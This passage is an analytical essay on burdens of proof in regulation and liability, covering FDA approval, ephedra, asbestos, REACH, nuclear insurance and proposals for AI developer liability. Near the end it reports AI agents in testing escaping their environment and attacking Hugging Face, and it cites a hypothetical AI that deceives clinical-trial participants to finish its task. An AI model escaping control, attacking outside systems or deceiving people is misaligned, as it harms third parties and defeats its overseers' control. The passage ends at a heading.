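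For treatments tailored to very few patients, even one conventional trial may be impossible. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes a draft policy for such cases. Under the policy, evidence that a therapy corrects a known genetic cause of the disease would partly replace evidence from a large trial.

Emergency authorization lowers the standard of proof further. In a declared public health emergency, the FDA may allow a product if it "may be effective", its likely benefits outweigh its risks and no adequate approved alternative is available. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA authorized the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine in March 2020 on thin evidence and revoked the authorization in June. In December it authorized a vaccine under the same legal standard, which the manufacturers had far exceeded with a trial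 of more than 40,000 participants. *Peltzman Revisited*, a cost-benefit study, finds that the rapid approval of vaccines had unprecedented net benefits.

A manufacturer can sell many kinds of medical device without showing directly that they are safe and effective, if it shows that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. This route is called 510(k), after a section of the 1938 Act that Congress added in 1976. The older device may have reached the market the same way, and the chain can lead back to a product from before 1976 that nobody ever had to test. In 1996 the Supreme Court noted that a 510(k) review took the FDA an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for a full device approval.

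Comparing each device with its predecessor saves much repeated testing when devices barely change, but small differences can accumulate. If each generation of a device is 5% riskier than the last, and the regulator accepts 5% as equivalent every time, the tenth successor is 63% riskier than the original. The company DePuy used this route for a metal-on-metal artificial hip and recalled it in 2010, after about one in eight patients needed it replaced within five years. A regulator that compared each AI model only with its predecessor would face the same problem, perhaps within months.

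### Removing a drug is harder than refusing it

To refuse a new drug, the FDA needs only to find the evidence inadequate. To withdraw one, it must give notice, offer a hearing and make a formal finding, for instance that experience shows the drug to be unsafe, under the version of the 1938 Act in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938). The manufacturer can still bear the burden of persuasion in a withdrawal. In cases on animal drugs, where the law is worded similarly, courts have required the agency to produce new evidence of a safety problem and then required the manufacturer to prove that the drug is safe. The drug usually stays on sale during the dispute, so delay now benefits the manufacturer.

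The review of pre-1962 drugs has lasted decades. In May 2026, the FDA published a final decision on certain combinations of oestrogens and androgens, in a case that dates from 1976. A few cases remain open, including one on amphetamines, and the drugs involved may stay on the market until those cases end.

Withdrawals after accelerated approval have also been slow. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019. The agency proposed withdrawing approval in 2020 and did so in April 2023. Women could therefore still receive the drug for about four years after the trial result, even though it would have had little chance of approval if it had been new.

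Phenylephrine, a decongestant in many cold remedies, is a more extreme case. According to Asimov Press' *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs*, an expert panel reviewed fourteen studies of the oral form, most of them funded by its manufacturer. Only a few found any benefit, but the panel declared the drug safe and effective. It was still on sale fifty years later, when the FDA announced in November 2024 that it planned to remove the drug from the list of permitted ingredients. Hall (2025), in *The Reason for the Sneezing*, blames incentives, because once such a drug is on the list, nobody gains from paying for a study that might prove it useless. The companies that sell it can afford a trial but would lose sales if the drug failed.

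### Would companies test drugs anyway?

Peltzman's critics mostly dispute his numbers. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, instead defends approval by arguing that it creates knowledge and trust that a drug market would not supply by itself.

Patients often cannot tell whether a drug works even after taking it, because many would have recovered without it. Doctors see more cases but have the same problem. A company with a good drug could run a trial and publish the result, as Milgrom's model of disclosure predicts, but the model assumes buyers can trust what the seller publishes and notice what is missing, and few patients can judge a trial report. If buyers distrust every claim, an honest company may not recover the cost of testing, and patients may avoid drugs that would have helped them. An approval rule makes every seller run trials and give the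 full results to a regulator able to judge them. Patients can then trust a drug they know nothing about, which also benefits the companies that make good ones.

The thousand products that failed the efficacy review are good evidence for the first half of this argument, since companies had sold them for years without producing adequate trials. Phenylephrine is also evidence, and arguably so are food supplements, which American companies may sell without proving that they work. It is harder to show that approval increases trust, because almost every rich country has an approval system, which leaves few countries without one for comparison.

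Britain's system before 1971 suggests that doctors can be informed about drugs without a ban on unproven ones. A National Health Service committee classified drugs after their launch and sent its ratings to doctors, and the service could discourage them from prescribing products of "unproven value". Patients could get new drugs sooner, and British companies still discovered important ones. But the committee had to rely on whatever evidence companies chose to gather. A regulator could require trials and publish the results while letting doctors decide whether to prescribe the drug. Carpenter's argument about knowledge supports that system almost as well as it supports the FDA's. The case for banning sales rests more on the harm people would suffer while the trials were still running.

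## Chemicals and food supplements under opposite burdens

Food supplements and industrial chemicals are a better test of what a burden of proof achieves than drugs are, because similar products have faced opposite burdens. In the 1990s, American companies could sell a plant stimulant as a supplement until the FDA proved it dangerous, while a drug containing the same stimulant needed evidence before it could be sold. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to justify any restriction on an industrial chemical, whereas the European Union later made companies supply safety data or stop selling their chemicals. Neither comparison is a controlled experiment, because the supplement and the drug had different users, and the US and the EU differed in other ways.

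### Ephedra as a supplement

Ephedra is a shrub that contains ephedrine, a stimulant that raises blood pressure and heart rate. Companies sold it in pills for weight loss and energy, and the industry estimated that Americans took up to 3 billion servings a year.

The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 treats dietary supplements as a kind of food, and the FDA does not approve them before sale. To remove a supplement as unsafe, the FDA normally has to show that it poses a "significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury" when used as its label suggests, and the government bears the burden of proof on every element. A company that introduces a new ingredient must generally send the FDA some evidence of safety, but the Act exempted ingredients already on sale, including ephedra.

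In June 1997 the FDA proposed to ban supplements with 8 milligrams or more of ephedrine compounds per serving and to require labels to limit use to seven days. The agency had based the serving limit on only 13 reports of harm, according to testimony from Congress's audit office (Crosse 2003, *Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedra*). In 1999 the auditors criticized this basis for the limit, and the FDA withdrew both limits the next year.

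By October 2000 the FDA had received 1,398 reports of harm linked to ephedra, including 81 deaths, according to Consumer Reports' *Testimony On Dietary Supplements Before The Senate Commerce Committee*. Public Citizen's *Congressional Testimony on Dangers of Ephedra* quotes an internal FDA memo from March 2000 describing "very strong evidence" of a causal link in at least 108 reports. By July 2003 the total was 2,277, fifteen times as many as for any other herbal supplement. A study for the FDA estimated that the agency received reports of less than 1% of such events.

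One manufacturer, Metabolife, had far more information. It held 14,684 records of calls in which customers described health problems, including 18 heart attacks, 26 strokes, 43 seizures and five deaths. In February 1999 it told the FDA that no customer had ever reported a serious problem, although it had already received at least 138 reports of significant ones. The 1994 Act did not require companies to pass such reports to the FDA. Congress added that requirement for serious events in 2006, after the FDA had banned ephedra.

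Reports of this kind are weak evidence, because some users of any popular pill will have heart attacks anyway. The research organization RAND reviewed thousands of reports and found 21 serious cases with good records and no other evident cause, but even those did not prove that ephedra was responsible.

Large trials would have resolved more of the uncertainty, but companies did not have to run them, and the FDA thought it unethical to sponsor them. The published weight-loss studies often had fewer than 100 people per group. Even if one user in a thousand had a stroke during such a study, a group of 100 would have no strokes about nine times in ten. The FDA therefore argued partly by analogy. Mario Inchiosa, a pharmacologist it had commissioned, extrapolated from studies of adrenaline and concluded that 9 milligrams of ephedrine compounds a day might be dangerous.

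The FDA announced the ban in February 2004, and it took effect that April after a New Jersey court declined to suspend it immediately (FDA, 2004). In 2005, the company Nutraceutical, which defended doses of 10 milligrams a day or less, won in a Utah court. The judge held that weighing risks against benefits effectively made manufacturers prove a benefit, and that failing to find a safe dose does not prove that a low dose is harmful.

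An appeals court reversed this in August 2006. It found that the burden of proof had never shifted, because the FDA had itself gathered the evidence on both risks and benefits. It also found that this evidence made an unreasonable risk more likely than not. The government's brief in *Nutraceutical Corp. v. von Eschenbach* (Clement, Keisler and colleagues, 2007) describes the ban as the FDA's first on any supplement. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2007, almost ten years after the first proposal.

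### The same stimulant as a drug

A company that wanted to sell ephedrine as a slimming drug would have needed FDA approval, and therefore controlled trials. FDA's *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated* (2004) pointed out that manufacturers could still take this route, and explained why their existing studies would have failed. Detecting a rise of 4 to 6 points in blood pressure typically takes at least 100 patients, measured when the drug's effect is strongest. Most published studies had measured blood pressure when little ephedrine was left in the blood. For a drug, the FDA could have demanded a better trial and kept the product off the market in the meantime.

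Companies could already sell ephedrine without a prescription for asthma, because the FDA had accepted its safety and effectiveness for that use. The evidence, from 1973 and 1975 studies designed to test a different drug, was not especially strong. But the rules limited the dose, used a label warning to restrict sales to people with diagnosed asthma, and did not allow caffeine, which Metabolife's supplement contained, in the same pill.

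The FDA received fewer reports of harm from the asthma drugs than from the slimming supplements. The burden of proof is one possible reason. Another is that people take the asthma drugs for occasional attacks but take the supplements every day for weeks.

Phenylpropanolamine, a drug chemically similar to ephedrine, is a more informative comparison. Companies sold it in cold remedies and slimming pills. After reports of strokes, its manufacturers paid for a large study, which found an increased risk. In November 2000, the FDA asked them to stop selling it, and they did so voluntarily. Ephedra supplements stayed on sale for more than three years longer, without a comparable study.

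### Why an American court rejected the asbestos ban

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 also exempted products already on sale, so tens of thousands of existing chemicals could stay on the market without any safety testing. To order tests on one, the EPA first had to show that it might be dangerous or that large amounts were reaching people or the environment. A company with a new chemical had to notify the EPA, but could go ahead after 90 days unless the agency intervened. According to a count cited in Nakayama (1992), only four rules under the Act reduced exposure to chemicals, including the one on asbestos.

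Asbestos was expected to be easy to regulate because scientists had agreed since the 1960s that it caused cancer. The EPA spent ten years compiling a 45,000-page record, and in 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives by 2000, or 148 after discounting future lives, at a cost of $450–800 million.

Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of the ban. Judge Smith (1991), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, wrote that the EPA needed only "substantial evidence", which can be less than the weight of the evidence. This standard of proof was modest, but the EPA had difficulty because of how much it had to prove.

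The Act required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately. The court concluded that before banning a product, the agency had to assess milder options, such as warning labels and limits on use, and show that none would be enough. The EPA had compared a ban only with taking no further action.

Suppose a ban costs $100 million and saves ten lives, while workplace controls cost $20 million and save nine. The ban costs $10 million per life saved compared with doing nothing, but $80 million for the one additional life it saves compared with the controls. The court's comparison makes economic sense, but it multiplies the work, since an agency with thirty products and five options for each has 150 cases to analyse.

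The court also criticized the EPA for counting only the lives saved over the next thirteen years and treating all later ones as unquantified benefits. For asbestos pipe, the agency could therefore show about three lives saved, at $43–76 million each. A twenty-year-old starting work with asbestos would be at risk for decades after that period.

The court also faulted the EPA for declining to assess the dangers of the materials that would replace asbestos, some of which were known to cause cancer. Without that assessment, the court could not tell whether the ban would make workers safer. The EPA had let companies apply for a waiver where no substitute existed, but the judges noted that the waiver process put the burden on the applicant and refused to treat it as reducing the EPA's own burden.

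The EPA did not try again to ban an existing chemical under this part of the Act until Congress changed it in 2016. Many officials and campaigners blamed the law, but Rothschild (2023) used archival documents in *Unreasonable Risk* to argue that the agency could have justified the ban with information it already had. The agency had refused to quantify many of the ban's benefits and had spent years in dispute with the White House budget office. If Rothschild is right, the case is weaker evidence against the legal burden than is commonly thought. Even so, the burden determined who gained from the EPA's mistakes. Under an approval regime, the same gaps in the evidence would have kept asbestos off the market.

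### The American reform of 2016

Since 2016, a new chemical cannot go on sale until the EPA makes a finding about its risk. The agency can now order tests more easily and must review existing chemicals in order of priority. Congress also removed the "least burdensome" requirement and barred the EPA from considering cost when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. In exchange, the chemical industry got wider federal limits on state chemical laws. Rothschild considers this a poor bargain because the EPA still struggles to measure harm.

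For chemicals already on sale, the EPA must still justify a restriction. In March 2024 it banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that companies still imported, but gave some users up to twelve years to stop. That ban went before the Fifth Circuit too. According to Bloomberg Law's *Fifth Circuit Asked to Vacate, Strengthen EPA's Asbestos Ban* (2024), the challengers include chemical manufacturers, who argue that the ban goes too far, and groups of doctors, firefighters and chemical workers, who argue that it does not go far enough.

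### "No data, no market"

Europe once had a similar exemption. From 1981 companies had to test new chemicals, but not the roughly 100,000 that were already on the market. Authorities later selected only about 140 of these for detailed risk assessment. The exemption also gave companies a reason to keep using old, untested chemicals instead of developing new ones.

The EU's REACH regulation (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals) ended this exemption in 2007. A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a chemical per year must generally register it with safety data, and larger volumes require more tests. Companies had to register existing chemicals by deadlines in 2010, 2013 and 2018. Companies selling the same chemical share the data and its cost.

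By the 2018 deadline, about 13,600 companies had registered some 21,500 chemicals, in nearly 90,000 registrations. These registrations are the best evidence in either comparison that a reversed burden produces data, because the earlier European system covered the same industry in the same countries. The European Commission estimated that registration for the first two deadlines alone cost companies €2.3–2.6 billion.

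REACH registration is much weaker than drug approval, though. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) checks whether a file is complete but not whether its evidence is good, and a company can normally start selling after three weeks if it hears nothing. Registration therefore imposes a burden of production but does not require the company to persuade anyone that the chemical is safe.

Many registration files were poor. In 2018 ECHA examined 286 registrations more closely and found important safety information missing from 211, or 74%. It tends to pick files that look suspicious, so the share among all files was probably lower. German authorities screened files on high-volume chemicals more systematically and found problems in about a third. Companies often avoided a test by arguing that their chemical resembled one with known effects. The FDA had used the same kind of argument when it compared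 ephedra to adrenaline, but to support a ban.

ECHA originally had to check only 5% of files in each volume band, and the EU raised this to 20% in 2020. More checks may not be enough. If a company that leaves out a required test faces only an order to run it later, it saves the cost of the test if ECHA never checks and loses nothing if ECHA does. Even with a 90% chance of a check, the company can expect to save money by leaving the test out. The checks need to be backed by penalties, such as fines or loss of the registration.

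### From data to restrictions

To restrict a chemical under REACH, the authorities must still show an unacceptable risk. EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) counted 11 restrictions since 2022 and six more in the final stages of evaluation. These numbers understate the effect because one restriction can cover a whole family of chemicals. But the process is slow. ECHA proposed restricting added microplastics in January 2019, and the Commission adopted the restriction in September 2023. In January 2023, five countries proposed restricting PFAS, a family of thousands of very persistent chemicals. Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall suggested in spring 2026 that this restriction could still come by the end of the year, according to the Food Packaging Forum.

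REACH places a heavier burden on companies for a list of especially hazardous chemicals. After a set date, nobody may use a listed chemical without permission. An applicant must show that it controls the risk adequately, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. This part of REACH resembles an approval regime, but the list has only about 60 entries. For other chemicals, even when a file reveals a danger, little changes until an official reads it, recognizes the problem and builds a case for a restriction.

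In 2020 the Commission promised to revise REACH. Its Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected a draft in September 2025, and on 27 April 2026 Roswall announced that there would be no proposal (National Law Review, *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH*, 2026). The Commission still plans to simplify the rules and enforce them better by other means, according to C&I's *EU REACH regulation*. The trade association pinfa expects the Commission to work through committees of national governments (*REACH revision abandoned*, 2026). In *Brussels prepares closed-door rewrite of EU chemical rules*, Weizman (2026) called the plan to bypass the European Parliament a power grab that would please the chemical industry. The German industry association welcomed the decision as a step towards less bureaucracy, though the duty to register remains.

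### Europe banned asbestos before it reversed the burden

The EU decided to ban asbestos while its authorities still had to make the case for a ban. In 1999 it chose to end the remaining uses by 2005, two years before REACH took effect and moved the burden of proof to companies. Political will and the details of the American statute therefore mattered too. European courts also tend to examine a regulator's calculations less closely than the Fifth Circuit did.

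The EPA was not the only check on American asbestos use, which fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year by the early 2020s as workplace rules tightened and injured workers sued. Rothschild cites an estimate of more than 40,000 American deaths a year from asbestos. But asbestos diseases usually appear decades after exposure, so a ban in 1991 would have come too late for many of the victims.

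## Strict liability for damage

In 1973, the Fifth Circuit held in *Borel v. Fibreboard* that asbestos manufacturers were strictly liable to an insulation worker they had failed to warn. The claims that followed drove the largest producer, Johns-Manville, into bankruptcy in 1982. The trust that took over its debts has paid most claimants only a small fraction of the value of their claims. Strict liability made these companies pay without a regulator having to act, but only up to the value of their assets.

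### What the claimant still has to prove

Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove that the defendant was careless, but she must still prove damage and causation. In a product case she must usually also prove a defect, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning. American courts require no defect for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting, which carry a high risk of serious harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. If an explosion cracks a neighbour's wall, the blasting company must pay for the damage even if it followed every rule.

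Courts do not normally apply this category to activities in common use, so it excludes driving. An AI developer could argue that AI is now at least as common as driving. A claimant could answer that many people use AI models but very few companies train the most capable ones.

Under strict liability, courts do not have to judge whether the developer of a general-purpose AI system took enough care. *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (Fernandez, 2023) argues that they are badly placed to do so. No accepted standard separates safe systems from unsafe ones, and even specialists struggle to explain why a model produced a particular output.

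### Care and the amount of activity

The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard argument for strict liability in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under negligence, a company that takes the care the law requires pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. It therefore has a reason to be careful, but no reason to do less of something that is dangerous even when done carefully.

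Suppose a company could blast rock at four sites. Without protective mats, each blast causes an average of $100,000 in damage to the neighbours. Mats cost $20,000 per site and reduce the damage to $50,000, so a court would consider it careless not to use them.

| Site | Profit before mats and damage | Gain or loss to society, with mats |
|---|---|---|
| A | $150,000 | +$80,000 |
| B | $90,000 | +$20,000 |
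| C | $60,000 | −$10,000 |
| D | $30,000 | −$40,000 |

The company buys the mats under both rules. Under negligence it blasts at all four sites, because each earns more than the $20,000 the mats cost, and society gains $50,000 overall. Under strict liability it also pays for the $50,000 of remaining damage, so it blasts only at A and B, and society gains $100,000.

A court could in principle get the same result by ruling that blasting at C and D was itself careless. Shavell argues that courts rarely know enough to do this. They can check whether a company used mats, but not how much each project was worth to it. Similarly, a court could assess how well an AI developer isolated a dangerous experiment, but would find it much harder to judge whether the developer should have run half as many experiments.

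Strict liability, in turn, gives victims less reason to avoid harm. If the company always pays, for example, neighbours have less reason to build their houses further away. Shavell found that no liability rule gives both sides the right incentive to limit their activity. Strict liability is therefore best suited to cases where victims can do little to protect themselves. Customers who understand the risk will pay less for a dangerous product, so the market already discourages companies from selling one. Third parties have no such influence, which is a good reason for AI bills to concentrate on them.

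In *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?*, Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024) mention the effects of strict liability on both care and activity, and suggest that the risks inherent in AI could justify moving European law towards it.

### Harms too large to pay for

Shavell's result assumes that the company can pay for any damage it causes. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 in 10,000 risk of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $1 million. A safeguard that cost $5 million and halved the risk would be worth $50 million to society and only $500,000 to the company.

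Insurance can fill part of this gap, since an insurer with more money than the company will want to see the safeguard before it sells a policy. But insurers limit their cover, particularly for new risks and for losses that could affect many customers at once, such as those a flaw in a widely used AI model could cause.

A claim also requires a surviving claimant and a working court. Families can sue over a death, but a catastrophe that killed most people would leave hardly anyone to sue or be sued. Liability for human extinction therefore adds nothing to a developer's incentives.

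In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell compared liability with regulation, which sets safety rules in advance. Liability works better when companies know more about their risks than a regulator does, and it is cheaper to run because courts act only after harm occurs. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm, or when they would probably escape a lawsuit because the harm is widely spread, appears years later or is hard to trace.

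Developers of models with dangerous capabilities know far more about them than officials do, which favors liability, but they could not pay for mass harm, which favors regulation. Shavell recommends using both in such cases, with regulation setting a minimum and liability giving companies a reason to do more where they know of a danger that the rules missed.

### How the United States insures nuclear reactors

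American nuclear law has combined the two since the 1950s. A 1957 government study estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, but private insurers offered only $60 million of coverage. Companies were unwilling to build reactors with so little insurance. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government coverage and capped liability at the combined $560 million.

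Congress later replaced most of the government's money with money from the industry. By 2024 the operator of a large reactor had to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident cost more than that, every operator in the country would owe up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in annual instalments. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and these payments together came to roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that amount, although the Act commits Congress to considering further compensation. The same money also covers suppliers and anyone else who might be liable, so victims don't have to work out which company was responsible.

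In return, Congress in 1966 required operators to waive some of their defences after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". An operator could then no longer argue that it had taken care, that the claimant was partly to blame, or that a short deadline for suing had passed. Claimants would still have to prove damage and causation.

No accident has triggered the waiver. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that too little radiation had escaped for the accident to qualify. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, much of it to people who had evacuated or lost income. About 2,000 residents also sued over illnesses. In 1996 a federal judge ruled against them because they could not show that they had received enough radiation to cause the illnesses. The waiver would not have helped these residents, since it removes arguments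 about fault and their claims failed on causation.

Nuclear operators in Japan face strict liability without a cap, but at the time of the 2011 Fukushima disaster they had to carry only ¥120 billion of insurance per site. Compensation has since passed ¥10 trillion, more than eighty times as much. The operator, TEPCO, survived only because the government financed the payments and took control of the company. Unlimited liability thus led to a public rescue, as capped liability probably would have.

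### What the cap is worth to the industry

A cap on liability is a hidden subsidy, equal to what operators would otherwise pay to insure the harm above the cap. Dubin and Rothwell (1990) estimated this subsidy for nuclear power from the prices insurers charged for the cover they did sell. Their estimate was about $60 million per reactor per year before 1982, and $22 million after Congress enlarged the industry's pool in 1988. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected their calculation and got about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of nuclear power.

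The highest of these figures is a hundred times the lowest. Part of the difference comes from changes in the law, but most comes from assumptions about accidents that have never happened. A large reactor generates around 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so a $22 million subsidy is worth about 0.3 cents per kilowatt-hour and a $600,000 subsidy is worth almost nothing. Estimates vary this much even for a technology with decades of operating records, so a reliable figure for AI is unlikely.

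It is also unclear whether the cap made reactors less safe. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), reasoning that operators still had to satisfy the regulator and could still lose their own plants. Both incentives are strong, which makes the effect of liability hard to isolate. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety did not decline when American plants passed to owners with stronger reasons to maximize profit, and that some measures of safety improved. Unsafe plants tend to be shut down and then earn nothing, which gives owners a reason to keep them safe. This incentive is weaker for AI developers, who can often keep selling a model after it has caused harm.

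The shared pool may have improved safety, because each nuclear operator would have to pay for a serious accident at any other operator's plant. After Three Mile Island, operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades their plants, and a mutual insurer took its ratings into account. Emergency shutdowns became much rarer over the next two decades. But the regulator also tightened its rules after the accident, and operators feared that a second one would end the industry, so the decline is only suggestive evidence that pooling improved safety.

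### Weil's proposal for AI

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil instead proposes treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable for the harm it caused. He would also require them to carry insurance, with coverage that increased with their models' dangerous capabilities.

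Some catastrophes would be too large for anyone to insure or pay for, so courts could never collect damages afterwards. Weil proposes that courts charge developers for this risk in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that suggest a catastrophe was possible. In one of his examples, an AI system has to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives participants, and some are injured. Ordinary damages would cover the injuries. Punitive damages would charge the developer for releasing a system that would deceive people to finish its task, without knowing that it would do so only on this small scale.

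Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $100 million. It also has a 10% chance of causing a related accident that does $2 million of damage. To make the developer bear the full risk, the court should award punitive damages of

$100 million / 0.10 = $1 billion

if the smaller accident happens. The developer can then expect to pay $100 million on average for the catastrophic risk, plus $200,000 for the ordinary one. It will buy any safeguard that costs less than the risk it removes.

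The award in this example is 500 times the ordinary damages, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil's damages would require neither malice nor recklessness, which he acknowledges is a break with current doctrine. A statute could change that requirement but not the constitutional limit, so supporters would have to persuade courts to compare the award with the catastrophe that might have happened.

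Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) follows the nuclear model more closely. It proposes making frontier developers strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophes and near misses, up to a cap, and requiring them to insure against that liability. This liability is easier to insure than Weil's version, but nobody pays for the risk above the cap.

### Objections to strict liability for AI

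Uncertain causation is a problem for both proposals. If a criminal uses a model to help build a weapon, the victims may never learn which model it was, or whether the criminal would have succeeded without it. Weil's punitive damages also require a smaller accident of a related kind. A model that behaved well until it could do enormous harm would cause no such accident first. Weil replies that developers respond to the liability they expect, so his rule could influence them before any accident. That is true only if they think smaller accidents are likely and traceable. He accepts that governments need other tools for dangers that would appear without warning.

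Critics also worry about overdeterrence. A jury that overestimated the chance of catastrophe tenfold would award $10 billion instead of $1 billion in the example above. A regulator would need a similar estimate to set a release threshold, and current law also relies on a guess, since it in effect treats the uninsurable risk as zero. But a regulator can revise its threshold as evidence arrives, while a single jury's mistake could bankrupt a developer whose model was worth having.

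A related objection is that developers capture only part of the benefit of their work. Suppose a model brings society $100 million in benefits, of which its developer earns $20 million, and causes an expected $50 million in harm. Society gains from the release, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $30 million and would not release the model. Weil proposes subsidizing the benefits directly and still charging developers for the harm. An exemption from liability is a poorly targeted subsidy because it is worth more to developers whose models cause more harm. I find this convincing in principle, though it depends on governments paying the subsidy.

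Strict liability raises a harder problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Their developers cannot withdraw a model after release or see who uses it, and many earn nothing from it directly. A university that released a model might face claims for harm that occurred after a stranger removed its safeguards. Weil would not exempt such developers, since an irreversible release is a reason for more caution. But a large company could buy insurance and keep releasing capable models, while a university would probably stop, even if the models' expected benefits exceeded their expected harm.

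### Present law and the bills before Congress

Claimants already bring strict liability claims against AI companies, mostly under product liability law. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. Florida's suit against OpenAI also combines strict liability with negligence and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. Pleading negligence as well protects claimants if a court rules that a chatbot is not a product, which would defeat their product claims.

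The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act) would go further. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November 2026 and a discussion draft in early December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government test and block models, and would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. The report leaves open whether a victim would also have to prove carelessness. If not, the rule would be close to the strict liability that Weil wants, but without his punitive damages. The word "unintended" suggests that the rule covers an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer on its own initiative, but perhaps not one that does so on a criminal's instructions.

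A Rhode Island bill, S 358, took a similar approach in 2025 but did not pass that year. It would have made developers of large models strictly liable to people who were not using the model when the model did something that would be a tort if a human did it, and that the user neither intended nor foresaw. This is narrower than liability for all damage, because a claimant would still have to show that the model's conduct fell below the legal standard for a person. Other states moved away from liability after California's governor vetoed a frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that three later state bills left out SB 1047's liability provisions and focused on transparency.

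Members of Congress disagree about whether to expand or limit AI developers' liability. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The AI LEAD Act of 2025 would treat AI systems as products, but one of its main grounds for liability is a failure to exercise reasonable care (Reason, *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, 2025). The RISE Act of 2025 would give developers a conditional shield from lawsuits in exchange for disclosing information about their models' training and specifications (VentureBeat, *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, 2025).

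### What California alleges against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights shared by a whole community. The complaint does not seek damages for Hugging Face.

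Much of the complaint concerns what OpenAI knew and failed to do. It alleges that the company:

- tested models it knew to be dangerous, without the safeguards it uses in released products;
- used a flawed test environment, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped;
- broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it controlled and monitored its tests.

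The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". What OpenAI knew matters because in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held that lead paint manufacturers were liable for a public nuisance only if they had actually known of the hazard. OpenAI holds most of the evidence of what it knew. The state says the company answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

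OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the safeguards and reports that followed the attack (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This could be a useful defence in a negligence case, where courts consider what other careful companies do, but it would be irrelevant under strict liability.

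California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. The total would be much larger if the court counted a violation for every customer the company misled.

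If Hugging Face sued under a strict liability rule, it would need to prove only that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, which OpenAI has already admitted, and what the attack cost. The damages might be modest, since the intruders reached only five customer datasets, so ordinary strict liability would add little to OpenAI's incentive to prevent such attacks. Weil's punitive damages are meant for this kind of case, and a court applying them would have to estimate how much worse the attack could have been.

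Hugging Face was also fortunate that it could identify its attacker. A smaller victim with poor logs might know only that someone had broken in, and strict liability would not help it until it could prove who had done so.

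## Presumed defect, fault and causation in damages claims

Even under strict liability, a claimant who cannot show what went wrong inside a product usually loses. Some laws therefore presume what is hardest to prove, which may be the defect, the defendant's fault, or the causal link to the damage. The most important example for AI is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

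### What the directive covers

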